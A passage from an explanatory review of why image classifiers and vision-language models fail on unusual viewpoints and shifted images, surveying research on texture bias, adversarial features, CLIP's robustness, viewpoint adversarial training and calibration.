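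However, the comparison is uneven because, by the paper's measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates hard edges between tiles, and modern training methods that blank out parts of pictures may prepare networks for such edges. The table is better evidence that training matters, since the two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture and were given the same test.

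Other work also undermines the original measurement. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores as much as training on repainted pictures did. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people often disagreed about which texture a repainted picture contained. When convolutional networks could choose from all their labels instead of only the relevant ones, they named the shape in 4% of the pictures, the texture in 21%, and neither in about three-quarters.

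Kim and colleagues also object to reporting a network's preference for shape or texture without its accuracy on each. A network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same 80% "shape bias" as one that names 80% and 20%. The score can rise just because a network has become worse at recognising textures. This makes several recent results harder to interpret. *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025) reports more shape-based choices after early training on line drawings, and *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports the same for training guided by language. Both used pictures in which shape and texture conflict.

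A more direct test is to remove texture completely. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that convolutional networks were much worse than people at naming black silhouettes. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 newer and older models on 80 of the silhouettes. Of these models, 34 were more accurate than the ten people in the original experiment. The people saw each silhouette for less than a third of a second and averaged only 72%, and some of the models had an extra step fitted to other silhouettes. Even so, dependence on texture is no longer a good general description of image models. Only four of the 34 matched people in which silhouettes they got wrong, so the other 30 may still be using the outlines differently from people.

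Reliance on local shape better fits the failures with turned objects, because turning an object changes the outlines of its parts. Texture preference is a poor explanation for them, since an overturned bus has the same paint as an upright one.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Some features that predict the label may be too faint for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image collections contain many such features. They call these features non-robust because a tiny change to the pixels can remove or reverse them. On this view, an attacker who makes a network label a dog as a cat has added a feature to the image that does predict cats, though people can't see it.

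If so, a network should be able to learn from the invisible signs alone. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took a photograph of, say, a dog and changed its pixels slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", although people would still see a dog. They did this for every picture in a training collection, choosing each new class at random, and trained a new network on the result.

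The labels in this collection look random to a person, but the new network trained on it classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs far better than chance. The visible objects had no connection with the new labels, so the network must have learned from the faint changes to the images. Those changes must resemble patterns in real photographs of the objects the labels name.

In a second version of the experiment, every dog was labelled "cat", every cat was given some other fixed label, and so on. A network that learned from what people can see would then call an ordinary dog a cat. But the trained network classified ordinary photographs correctly much of the time, because it had learned from the faint patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment, but argues that some attacks don't use such patterns and exploit blind spots in one particular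 set of weights.

#### Crowded features

Recent work asks why such small changes have so much effect inside a network. One answer is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has numbers to store them in. Suppose it stores three features in two numbers, as three directions 120° apart. The cosine of 120° is −0.5, so the features interfere:

reading for *A* = *A* − 0.5*B* − 0.5*C*

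An attacker can lower the reading for *A* by 1 without changing *A* itself, by raising both *B* and *C* by 1. With thousands of features, the attacker has many more ways to do this. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents this as an addition to the account by Ilyas and colleagues, because the arrangement of features determines which small changes work.

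*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less interference between them. On artificial data where the researchers knew which features were non-robust, the network dropped exactly those.

Like other explanations of pixel attacks, this one does little to explain viewpoint errors. It could be more relevant when equipment changes. If one camera's processing leaves a faint pattern that happens to correlate with a diagnosis, a network could learn that pattern even though people looking at the pictures would not notice it.

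### Invariance that the architecture lacks

A network is invariant to a change if the change can't affect its output. Most convolutional networks shrink the picture as they process it, often by keeping only every second value. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, argued that this step breaks the invariance to shifts that convolution seems to provide by running the same filters over the whole picture.

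For example, a filter might produce a row of eight responses, the fourth of which marks an edge. The network keeps the second, fourth, sixth and eighth values.

| | Filter responses | Values kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0 0 0 6 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 |
| Picture moved by one pixel | 0 0 0 0 6 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |

The edge has disappeared from the second row. Real networks lose less because neighbouring responses overlap. Blurring the responses before dropping values reduces the loss further. ResNet-50 halves the picture's width and height five times, so only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are sure to keep its responses the same, apart from effects at the picture's borders. Those shifts are one in 1,024 (32 × 32) of the possible shifts. A vision transformer has a similar problem, because moving the picture by one pixel changes the contents of every patch.

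Networks can handle a change much better when they have built-in invariance to it. In another of Madan and colleagues' experiments, networks had to recognise handwritten digits in positions where they had never seen those digits. ResNet-18 normally ends by averaging its responses over all positions. When the researchers removed that step, its accuracy on the unseen combinations of digit and position fell to the level of guessing.

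No equivalent step exists for turning an object in depth. Shifting a picture or rotating it flat moves existing pixels, but turning a bus to show its underside adds pixels that the first picture didn't contain, and no fixed calculation can work out what they should be. So equivariant networks, which have some kinds of rotation built in, can guarantee the right behaviour for flat rotations but not for new sides of an object, whose appearance a network has to learn from examples.

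Architecture alone does not explain well which networks fail most. None of the common designs has built-in invariance to rotation in depth, which changes the side of an object that faces the camera. Abbas and Deny found that changing the design made little difference to how much accuracy networks lost on rotated objects. The missing invariance helps explain why networks need such varied training pictures. People may not have it built in either, since they need extra viewing time to recognize rotated objects.

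### Many networks that fit the same data

Chance affects what a network learns, even when the training pictures and the architecture are fixed. A number called the random seed sets the network's starting weights and the order in which it receives the training pictures.

A classifier with only two clues shows how this can matter. Let *a* stand for the animal's shape and *b* for the background, each equal to +1 if it suggests a cow and −1 if it suggests a seal. The classifier answers "cow" when

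score = *w*ₐ*a* + *w*ᵦ*b*

is above zero. If the two clues agree in every training photograph, each step of training changes both weights by the same amount. The difference between the weights therefore stays at its random starting value. Suppose training continues until the weights add up to 4.

| | Starting weights (shape, background) | Final weights | Score, cow in a pasture | Score, cow on a beach |
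|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | 0.3, −0.1 | 2.2, 1.8 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Second seed | −0.2, 0.3 | 1.75, 2.25 | 4.0 | −0.5 |

Two classifiers can give identical scores to every photograph like those in training, yet differ on a photograph of a cow on a beach, which one labels correctly and the other labels a seal. Ordinary tests don't detect this difference because their photographs resemble the training set.

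D'Amour and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained the same network repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary test images but differed more on some shifted ones. The copies had the same architecture and training data, so neither architecture nor missing viewing angles could explain these differences.

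Comparisons between models are weaker evidence. The nine models that Michalkiewicz and colleagues tested mostly classed different views as unusual. For any two models, on average only 12% of the views that at least one classed as unusual were classed that way by both. But these models were trained on different collections, so different angles may have been missing from each.

Chance also can't explain errors that networks share. In the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, ResNet-50 often gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3. Two networks with different random starting points would be unlikely to match that often unless their shared training data or similar designs led to the same mistakes.

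### Which cause does each remedy assume?

Several causes can contribute to one error. A network may mislabel an overturned bus because its training images showed few buses from below, its design can't make up for that, and the features it relies on are no longer visible. The random seed may then determine which of two almost equally likely wrong labels the network gives.

Of these explanations, missing data and shortcuts overlap the most. If half the cows in a collection stood on beaches, the network would train on more beach scenes, and grass would also stop being a useful clue. The two explanations call for different new data, however. More pictures of cows from unusual angles should help if the training data lacks those angles, even if every picture shows a pasture, but they won't stop the network from using the pasture as a shortcut.

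| Remedy | Cause it assumes |
|---|---|
| Add pictures from rare angles | The training data lack those angles |
| Vary backgrounds or textures at random during training | The network uses them as shortcuts |
| Train on pictures with small adversarial changes to the pixels | The network uses patterns that people can't see |
| Design a network whose output can't change when the picture shifts or rotates | The architecture lacks the invariance |
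| Train several copies and choose one by its results on shifted images | The training data leave the choice between clues open |

The right remedy also depends on the subject of the pictures. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on several kinds of image and found that removing colour hurt performance only a little on everyday photographs but considerably on most of their medical collections. Randomly changing the colours in training might stop a network from using colour as a shortcut for recognising chairs, but in a network that examines skin or blood cells, it could remove evidence that doctors use for diagnosis.

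## Have larger models and more data solved the problem?

Larger models and more data have solved part of the problem. Models trained on large, varied collections of web images lose far less accuracy on new photographs of everyday objects than the ImageNet networks of the 2010s. But unusual camera angles and some simple changes to an image still cause many errors. Gains in average accuracy have also been a poor guide to how a model performs in the worst conditions.

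### Better models also do better on shifted images

The optimistic case begins with the second ImageNet test set, known as ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on the old and new images and found that the results lay close to a straight line. In percentages,

accuracy on new images = 1.11 × accuracy on old images − 20.2

A model that gets 60% on the old images should therefore get about 46% on the new ones, and a model that gets 80% should get about 69%. Each point gained on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one. Developers who only tried to raise ordinary accuracy also improved their models on photographs that nobody had tuned them for.

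*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar relationships for satellite images, wildlife cameras at new locations and objects in new poses. The relationship was weaker for some kinds of artificial image damage and for tissue slides from different hospitals, so a better score on slides from familiar hospitals does not reliably predict a better score at a new one.

Moving along the line also closes the gap slowly. A model that halves its error rate on the old images, from 40% to 20%, still gets 31% of the new ones wrong. The best model in the 2019 comparison had the right label among its top five guesses for 90% of the new images, about the same as the best entry in the 2013 ImageNet contest on the old ones. People, by contrast, do about equally well on both sets, according to a later experiment that Taori and colleagues cite.

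### Measuring robustness separately from accuracy

Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% on standard images to 75% on shifted ones, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with five for the first. Effective robustness measures how far a model's accuracy on shifted images exceeds what its accuracy on standard images predicts. Taori and colleagues based that prediction on a trend fitted to 78 ordinary models trained only on ImageNet.

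EfficientNet-L2, for example, was trained on 300 million extra images and scored 88.3% on the standard ImageNet images. The trend predicts a score of 79.7% on ImageNetV2, a loss of 8.6 points. The network actually scored 80.8%, a loss of 7.5 points, so its effective robustness was about 1.1 points. It was also the best network in Abbas and Deny's test of rotated objects, but it still lost 14.5 points there.

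The result depends on the shape of the trend. The straight line from 2019 would predict only 77.8% for this model, putting it three points above the trend instead of one. That line was fitted to models with at most 83% accuracy, so it may not hold at 88%. Taori and colleagues fitted their trend on a scale that stretches values near 0% and 100%, so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as one from 50% to 67%. An effective robustness of a point or two on ImageNetV2 is therefore small, and another reasonable choice of curve could change it noticeably.

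Extra training data was the only intervention that improved robustness to several kinds of natural shift, and it did not always help. Networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained about 1.5 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from Google's internal collection gained nothing (−0.2). When Taori and colleagues trained networks on smaller parts of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of its images, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. So the number of images alone does not explain why some of the larger collections helped.

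### Where CLIP's robustness came from

CLIP produced a much larger gain. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models from Natural Language Supervision*, where they compared its largest version with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet.

| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
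| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Drawings, sculptures and other depictions (ImageNet-R) | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Photographs that had fooled a ResNet-50 (ImageNet-A) | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, and ResNet-101 is a close relative. A test built from one model's errors can be hard mainly for that model. Taori and colleagues found that models slightly better than ResNet-50 gain at least eight points on this set for every extra point on ImageNet. Nobody selected the ObjectNet photographs in this way, so the 40-point gain there is better evidence. Those photographs vary the object's rotation, the camera position and the room together, so the score does not show how much CLIP improved on each.

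CLIP was trained on more images than earlier networks, from more varied sources, and it also learned from captions and used a different training objective. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these factors separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. In one experiment, they recovered the original captions of several hundred thousand ImageNet photographs and trained models on the photographs and captions in the way that CLIP was trained. These models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of CLIP's training images caused most of its gain in robustness, and that the captions and the training objective contributed little or nothing.

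Captions still matter indirectly, because they let developers use hundreds of millions of web images that nobody has labelled by hand. But adding captions to a narrow collection, such as one hospital's scans, is unlikely to make a model robust.

### Did the training data already include the shifted images?

If CLIP's training images included many drawings, a test on drawings does not measure how well it handles something new. The same test was much harder for the ResNet-101 in the table, which was trained almost entirely on photographs. CLIP's high score shows that it is useful on drawings, but is weaker evidence of how it would handle a change absent from its training data.

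Exact copies of test images seem to be a minor issue. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for copies of images from 35 test collections. Typically, about 2% of a collection had a match, with hardly any effect on accuracy. It is harder to rule out an effect from images that are merely similar. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed web images that were more similar to the test images than anything in ImageNet's training set was. Models trained on the remaining images did worse on some tests but kept most of their robustness.

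For a later study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), much of the same team built a web collection of only natural photographs and trained CLIP models on it. These models did much worse on drawings and other depictions, so a good part of CLIP's success on such images had come from training on similar ones. The earlier study had removed only the closest matches, which left plenty of other drawings in the training data and may be why it found so little effect.

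Another way around the problem is to test models on newly made images. Jia and colleagues used a recent image generator to produce pictures of ten kinds of animal from descriptions such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". A search program combined and altered the descriptions over eight rounds, keeping those whose pictures most often fooled a classifier. CLIP classified 38.25% of the resulting pictures correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing, and SigLIP 2 did better than CLIP.

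These pictures can't have been in CLIP's training data, but the search was designed to find failures, so 38% is not an estimate of accuracy on new pictures in general. The test also treats the animal named in the description as the correct label, even though an image generator may draw a dog so strange that people would struggle to recognize it too.

### Simple alterations still cause errors

Chat models that accept images can answer hard questions about a photograph, yet small changes to the picture can affect them more than large ones. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested this in *VLM-RobustBench* on open models with 4 to 30 billion weights. They altered pictures in 49 ways, most of them at three strengths, which gave 133 settings, and asked the models multiple-choice questions about the altered pictures. One of the two question sets, MMBench, depends heavily on the pictures, and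 nine models averaged about 47 points more on it with them than without them.

| Alteration | Average loss on MMBench |
|---|---|
| Strongly darkened | 1.6 points |
| Mildly distorted, as if seen through frosted glass | 8.1 points |
| Colours inverted | 10.1 points |
| Turned upside down (vertical flip) | 10.3 points |

Depending on the model, 64% to 91% of the mild alterations lowered performance by at most one point. The largest losses, of 26 to 34 points, came from a few alterations that stretched parts of the image or changed its resolution. Saxena and colleagues suspect that these alterations disturb the small patches that a vision transformer divides an image into, while darkening leaves the patches' structure intact. They did not test this explanation directly.

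Some of these losses may not be due to brittleness. A horizontal flip changes the correct answer to a question about what is on the left of a picture, but the researchers kept the questions and answers the same. People might also fail on the most strongly altered pictures. The mild frosted-glass effect is better evidence of brittleness, since it leaves the content of a picture easy to see.

#### Moving, shrinking and rotating an object

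An earlier test changed the object instead of the whole picture. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced V²R-Bench, a set of 428,000 images in which a program varies an object's position, size, rotation within the image plane, and surroundings. Twenty-one vision-language models had to name the object from 90 classes or give the direction of an arrow. GPT-4o, the best at naming objects, was right on 31.5% of images when position varied, 31.9% for size, 29.8% for rotation and 26.7% for surroundings.

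These scores are low, but they don't show how much the changes reduced accuracy, because the results include no score for unchanged images. The results table also appears to contain errors. InternVL-Mono and Llama 3.2 11B, which come from different developers, have exactly the same eight accuracy figures. For 13 of the 21 models, both accuracies under changed rotation are identical to those under changed surroundings. The comparisons between models and between kinds of change therefore deserve little weight.

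V²R-Bench also scores consistency, as 1 minus the standard deviation of accuracy across the variations. A model that is nearly always wrong scores high on this measure because its accuracy barely varies. Phi-3-Vision scored 100% for consistency on rotated objects but named only 1.8% of them correctly, close to the 1.1% expected from guessing.

Fan and colleagues ran a more useful experiment, which tested where chat models lose information. These models usually have an image network, a language model, and a connecting layer that converts the image network's output into a form the language model can use. The researchers trained a simple classifier to name the objects from the information before and after the connecting layer. For LLaVA-1.5, accuracy fell from 44.2% before the layer to 3.2% after it. For Qwen2-VL, whose image network was trained together with its language model, accuracy rose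 from 44.6% to 65.9%. A chat model can therefore be much worse at naming objects than the image network inside it, but this loss is avoidable.

Some newer models have clearly improved at recognising shape. In Athreya and Malladi's test, they scored higher than humans on black silhouettes. But silhouettes, flips and flat rotations don't show a new side of an object, so success on them is only indirect evidence of how well models handle changes in camera angle.

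### New camera angles

A fair test of larger models should separate unusual views from accidental ones, in which the camera position hides an object's three-dimensional shape, because more training data can't help with accidental views. Michalkiewicz and colleagues took the 3% of views where a small camera movement most changed a model's description of the object, and sorted these unstable views into accidental and unusual ones. Models rarely agreed on which views were unusual, but two models agreed on average on about half of the views that at least one of them classed as accidental. This makes sense if accidental views depend mainly on the object's shape, and unusual ones on what each model learned.

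The researchers then tested recognition on Common Objects in 3D, the videos filmed by people walking around objects. When CLIP matched images to category names, it was right on 78.6% of stable views, 68.5% of unusual views and 48.4% of accidental views. The researchers also trained a new final layer on these categories for CLIP and the other models, which made CLIP much more accurate.

| Model, with a new final layer | Stable views | Unusual views | Accidental views |
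|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 99.9% | 99.1% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 98.8% | 95.2% | 77.5% |
| DINOv2 | 98.9% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| DeiT III | 96.1% | 74.6% | 73.5% |

SigLIP lost less than one point on unusual views, so the problem can nearly disappear for ordinary household objects filmed by a person walking around them. DINOv2, which learned from 142 million images without captions, lost 15 points, so a large training set doesn't guarantee good performance on unusual views. All four models lost 19 to 23 points on accidental views. In some of those frames, something briefly hid the object from the camera, which also removes information.

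The comparison between models is rough because each was tested on the views that were unusual for it. The results also depend on the objects. On rendered household products, SigLIP's accuracy fell from 96% on stable views to 82% on unusual ones. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and researchers have since developed methods such as Omniview-Tuning, intended to make this kind of model less sensitive to the camera's position.

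Chat models inherit some of these errors. LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP to process images, described a dresser shown from an accidental viewpoint as a book, and a mattress shown from an unusual one as a computer. Both descriptions were fluent and gave no sign that the view was poor.

#### What the newest models can do

Results for recent chat models vary with the task. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 came close to human accuracy on isolated rotated objects. In *Lost in Space?* (Deng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 scored 0.66 on the harder task of judging how a camera moved between two photographs of the same scene. People score 0.91 on this task, and guessing gives 0.50. In *4MT-VLM*, GPT-5.6 Luna scored close to chance when it had to recognise a place from a new direction.

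These last two tasks show that a model can be very good at describing single photographs and still be unreliable at relating two views of the same thing. Relating views matters when someone compares photographs of a mole taken months apart from slightly different angles. Neither task involves naming an object, so a model could fail at both and still recognise an overturned bus. None of these tests covers the flagship models released in the autumn of 2026, which may do better.

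### Average gains and the worst case

Rare failures hardly affect an average. In the CLIP test on videos, unstable views made up at most 3% of all views. Even if every one of them were accidental, CLIP's average accuracy would be

0.97 × 78.6% + 0.03 × 48.4% ≈ 77.7%

which is less than one point below its accuracy on stable views. A developer who looked only at the average would barely notice a kind of view on which the model is wrong half the time.

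VLM-RobustBench shows that average and worst-case performance can change separately. The table compares three sizes of one model, Qwen3-VL. The last column gives each model's error rate relative to Gemma 3 12B's, averaged over all kinds of alteration.

| Size | Original pictures | Worst of the 133 settings | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 88.4% | 62.1% | 77.5% |
| 8 billion weights | 90.2% | 60.0% | 70.8% |
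| 30 billion weights | 90.7% | 61.3% | 62.9% |

Average relative error fell by nearly a fifth from the smallest model to the largest, while accuracy in the worst setting stayed about the same. With 869 questions, the differences in worst-setting accuracy are too small to distinguish from chance. The largest model activates only about 3 billion of its weights for each piece of input, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size. But the other model families show no clear improvement in the worst setting either.

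Strict worst-case accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in all 133 settings, so it can't exceed the accuracy in the single worst setting. For the largest Qwen model, that limit is 61.3%. Its strict worst-case accuracy could be much lower if different settings cause errors on different questions.

Average accuracy is still some guide to which of two models will do better in bad conditions. In the tests by Ruan and colleagues, Swin-B made fewer errors than ResNet-50 both on random views and on views found by search. But no one could have predicted Swin-B's high error rate on the views found by search from its low error rate on random views.

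## What reduces the failures, and what catches those that remain?

Training on many views of each object greatly reduces errors on views like those in training. It has helped much less on real photographs, and some models became worse at other tasks. Since no training method removes every error, users also need a warning when a particular answer may be wrong. The most useful warning so far is the classifier's own confidence, although it misses many errors and becomes less reliable when the images change.

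### Training on the views that fool a network

Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT) is adversarial training with camera positions in place of altered pixels. Ruan and colleagues, who developed it, used 1,000 synthetic objects, ten for each of 100 ImageNet classes, and held back one in ten for testing. The method has four steps:

1. Train a neural radiance field on pictures of each object, so that a program can render the object from new positions.
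2. Search for camera positions from which the current network misnames each object. The search, GMVFool, looks for up to 15 clouds of such positions per object.
3. Render pictures from inside those clouds and train the network on them together with ordinary ImageNet photographs, using one rendered picture for every 32 photographs.
4. Update the clouds, because the retrained network has different weak spots, and return to step 3.

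If *W* stands for the network's weights and *p* for an object's clouds, the aim is to

choose *W* to minimise the sum over objects of max over *p* of [average penalty over *p* + λ × entropy of *p*]

The search raises the value in the brackets and the training lowers it.

Searching again for all 900 training objects in each of the 60 rounds would take too long, so in each round after the first, the program repeats the search for only one randomly chosen object per class. It also renders some objects from clouds found for another object of the same class. This works because similar objects tend to fool a network from similar angles, as Ruan and colleagues saw with four different sofas. The borrowed clouds also add variety, which makes the network less likely to learn only a few viewpoints.

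The table shows accuracy on viewpoints that GMVFool found for the test objects.

| Extra training pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.98% | 29.10% |
| Common views of the objects | 19.30% | 46.48% |
| Random views | 33.52% | 67.34% |
| Views found by ViewFool (one cloud) | 58.75% | 82.03% |
| Views found by GMVFool (up to 15 clouds) | 59.61% | 83.13% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes hardly changed, which is an advantage over training against pixel attacks. The networks also improved on objects they had not trained on. When Alcorn and colleagues tried similar training with 3D models, the benefit did not extend to new objects.

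Training on random views alone accounts for 71% of the transformer's gain and 48% of the convolutional network's. The test also gives training on searched views an advantage, because the test views were found by the same kind of search. When a camera ends up in a bad position only by chance, accuracy on random views matters more, and training on searched views could have a smaller advantage there.

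In a longer paper, Ruan and colleagues trained eight networks with VIAT and tested them on ImageNet-V+. The three transformers scored 61% to 79%, but the five convolutional networks only 27% to 36%. ImageNet-V+ shows the same 1,000 objects as VIAT's training pictures, so these scores don't measure performance on new objects.

#### Why real photographs improved so little

Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT) raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by about 51 percentage points on synthetic objects shown from viewpoints found by adversarial search, but by only 1.5 points on ObjectNet's photographs of household objects in odd positions.

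| Test images | Ordinary training | After VIAT |
|---|---|---|
| Searched views of synthetic objects | 8.98% | 59.61% |
| ImageNet-V (other rendered objects, searched views) | 28.15% | 38.96% |
| Common Objects in 3D (walk-around videos) | 64.68% | 66.04% |
| ObjectNet | 35.92% | 37.39% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that had fooled a ResNet-50) | 19.03% | 20.32% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other depictions) | 45.06% | 46.51% |

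Accuracy rose by about as much on the images in the last two rows as on ObjectNet, although nobody chose those images for unusual camera angles. So even the 1.5-point gain may come from a general benefit of the extra training rather than from better handling of viewpoint.

The gain may be small because the network learned to recognise rendered objects from many sides but did not apply this to photographs. Abbas and Deny found a similar limit in EfficientNet-L2, which did well when a picture was rotated but not when the object itself was. Another possible reason is that the training left out the most important views. Its pictures never showed an object from below, whereas ObjectNet's workers photographed objects in many different rotations. ObjectNet's pictures also contain clutter, which VIAT does not address.

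The objects stay upright in the walk-around videos, so missing undersides can't explain the small gain there. But there was less room for improvement on those videos, since Abbas and Deny found that they lowered networks' accuracy by only about 5 points. In videos of five other kinds of object, accuracy gains ranged from 0.5 points for shoes to 5.5 points for cameras. VIAT is good evidence that a network can learn to recognise new objects from bad angles if the pictures look like its training pictures. It remains unclear whether the same training would work with many more real objects.

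### Pulling the views of one object together

If CLIP turns the front and back views of a chair into very different lists of numbers, the list for the caption "a chair" can't be close to both. In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models to produce similar lists for all views of an object.

The researchers collected 4.6 million captioned pictures of about 95,000 objects. Some were renderings of 3D models, and others came from videos of real objects. A vision-language model wrote the captions, but it also made viewpoint errors, such as calling a couch a bed when shown it from certain angles. The researchers avoided these errors by including the correct category in each request to the model.

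Before each round of training, a program averages the lists for all views of an object to find their centre, giving more weight to views that have close neighbours. It then picks the five views furthest from that centre. Training lowers

caption-matching penalty + λ × (distances of the outlying views from the centre)

The researchers moved only the outlying views, hoping to preserve the rest of what the model had learned. For the same reason, they kept the original weights fixed and trained a small number of additional ones, 6.6 million in a model with 151 million in total.

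The method also takes much less computing time than VIAT. One round takes about 12 hours on a single graphics processor for a small image network and 60 for a large one, whereas training a ResNet-50 with VIAT on only 1,000 objects takes around 400 hours.

The table shows accuracy before and after tuning for the smallest OpenCLIP model, an open-source version of CLIP, and for the largest MetaCLIP, the strongest model in the comparison.

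| Test images | Small OpenCLIP | Large MetaCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.5% → 67.8% | 79.1% → 77.7% |
| ImageNet-V+ (searched views) | 37.1% → 59.5% | 66.4% → 75.4% |
| Photographs of objects in unusual poses | 46.9% → 52.8% | 58.9% → 57.0% |
| Drawings and other depictions | 61.0% → 50.3% | 81.8% → 77.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures) | 75.8% → 65.0% | 84.1% → 84.0% |
| Average of all 12 tests | 54.6% → 56.0% | 66.6% → 66.5% |

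The gains on ImageNet-V+ overstate the benefit of tuning, because the tuning pictures included the collection of objects used to build that test. The photographs of unusual poses are a fairer test, and six of the seven models that Ruan and colleagues tuned gained between 4 and 8 points on them. The exception was the large MetaCLIP, the strongest model, which thus got no clear benefit from the method outside rendered images.

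Ruan and colleagues say that tuning preserved the models' original performance, but the small OpenCLIP lost nearly 11 points on drawings and on CIFAR-100, losses that averages partly hide. ImageNet accuracy held up, but the tuning also used ImageNet's own training photographs, so that accuracy is a poor measure of what the models forgot.

The large OpenCLIP's average accuracy on the four viewpoint tests rose by 8.9 points. Training on the new captioned pictures alone added 2.6 points, some added network layers contributed 1.5, and pulling the outlying views together contributed the remaining 4.8. Choosing the most distant views mattered less, since random ones did only about a point worse in a test on the small model.

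When the researchers used the tuned CLIP as the image network for the chat model LLaVA, the model's descriptions named the right object in 41.0% of ImageNet-V+ images, up from 32.1%. On real photographs of unusual poses, the figure rose only from 58.7% to 59.1%. Versions of CLIP trained against pixel attacks lowered both figures, which fits the earlier evidence that this training does not help with viewpoint.

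Training across viewpoints can also damage a model that is too weak for it. In *3D Primitives are a Spatial Language for VLMs* (2026), researchers trained chat models to give the same description of a scene from four camera positions. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose by 0.20 to 0.924 out of 1. But the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B became unstable, and 61 of its 100 test answers contained no object that the scoring program could read.

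Choosing a different pretrained model may help without any of this training, but the best choice depends on the task. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well image networks mark which parts of a picture belong to an object after the viewpoint changes. The DINO family, which learns from images without captions, did best, though the change affected every model. But when Michalkiewicz and colleagues tested how well models name objects, DINOv2 lost more accuracy on unusual views than CLIP and SigLIP did.

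### What mathematics can guarantee

Training gives no promise about any particular view. Two other approaches do, under narrow conditions.

An equivariant network has a built-in rule for how its internal responses change when the picture changes:

responses(turned picture) = rearranged responses(original picture)

Suppose a network applies one filter in four orientations, a quarter turn apart, and gets responses of 2, 7, 1 and 3 at the centre of a picture. Turning the picture by 90° changes their order to 3, 2, 7 and 1. If the network keeps only the largest response, it gets 7 both times, and the two results would match whatever its weights were. The match is exact for quarter turns on a square grid of pixels but only approximate for other angles, because a program has to estimate values between pixels.

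Ruan and colleagues note that work on built-in invariance has mainly dealt with changes to the flat image, including shifts, reflections and changes of size, rather than changes in viewing angle that reveal new sides of an object. Too much invariance can also do harm, since a network whose answer can't change when an image is mirrored can't tell a heart on the left from one on the right.

ViewRS, from the longer paper by Ruan and colleagues, does cover changes in camera position. It takes an ordinary classifier and makes a "smoothed" one, which averages the classifier's answers over many renderings from slightly different positions around the chosen viewpoint. If the leading label gets a share *p* of the answers, the smoothed classifier is certain to keep that label for any camera movement smaller than

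radius = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Here σ is the typical size of the random changes in position, and Φ⁻¹ is the same bell-curve function as in the argument about noise. With σ = 0.1, a label that gets 84% of the answers has a radius of 0.1, and one that gets 98% has a radius of about 0.2. With a radius of 0.1, the three camera angles can change by about 18°, 7° and 3°, but not all by that much at once.

VIAT raised ResNet-50's average radius from 0.105 to 0.150, and the share of objects that the smoothed classifier got right with a certificate rose from 41% to 77%. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier and covers only movements around one ordinary starting viewpoint. It is based on a sample of 1,000 renderings, so it holds with 99.9% confidence, and it assumes that the renderings look like the real object. The largest practical obstacle is that ViewRS requires a 3D model of the object.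 A developer can use it to compare classifiers before release, but a clinic can't use it to check a single photograph of a mole.

### Can one trust the confidence score?

To measure calibration, or how well stated confidence matches how often a classifier is right, testers group images by confidence and calculate

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of images in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

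Suppose a classifier assigns 90% confidence to 600 of 1,000 images and 60% to the other 400. At the hospital where its developers tuned it, it gets 540 of the first group and 240 of the second right, so its calibration error is zero. At a new hospital it assigns the same confidences but gets only 450 and 200 right, or 75% and 50%. Its calibration error there is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 percentage points.

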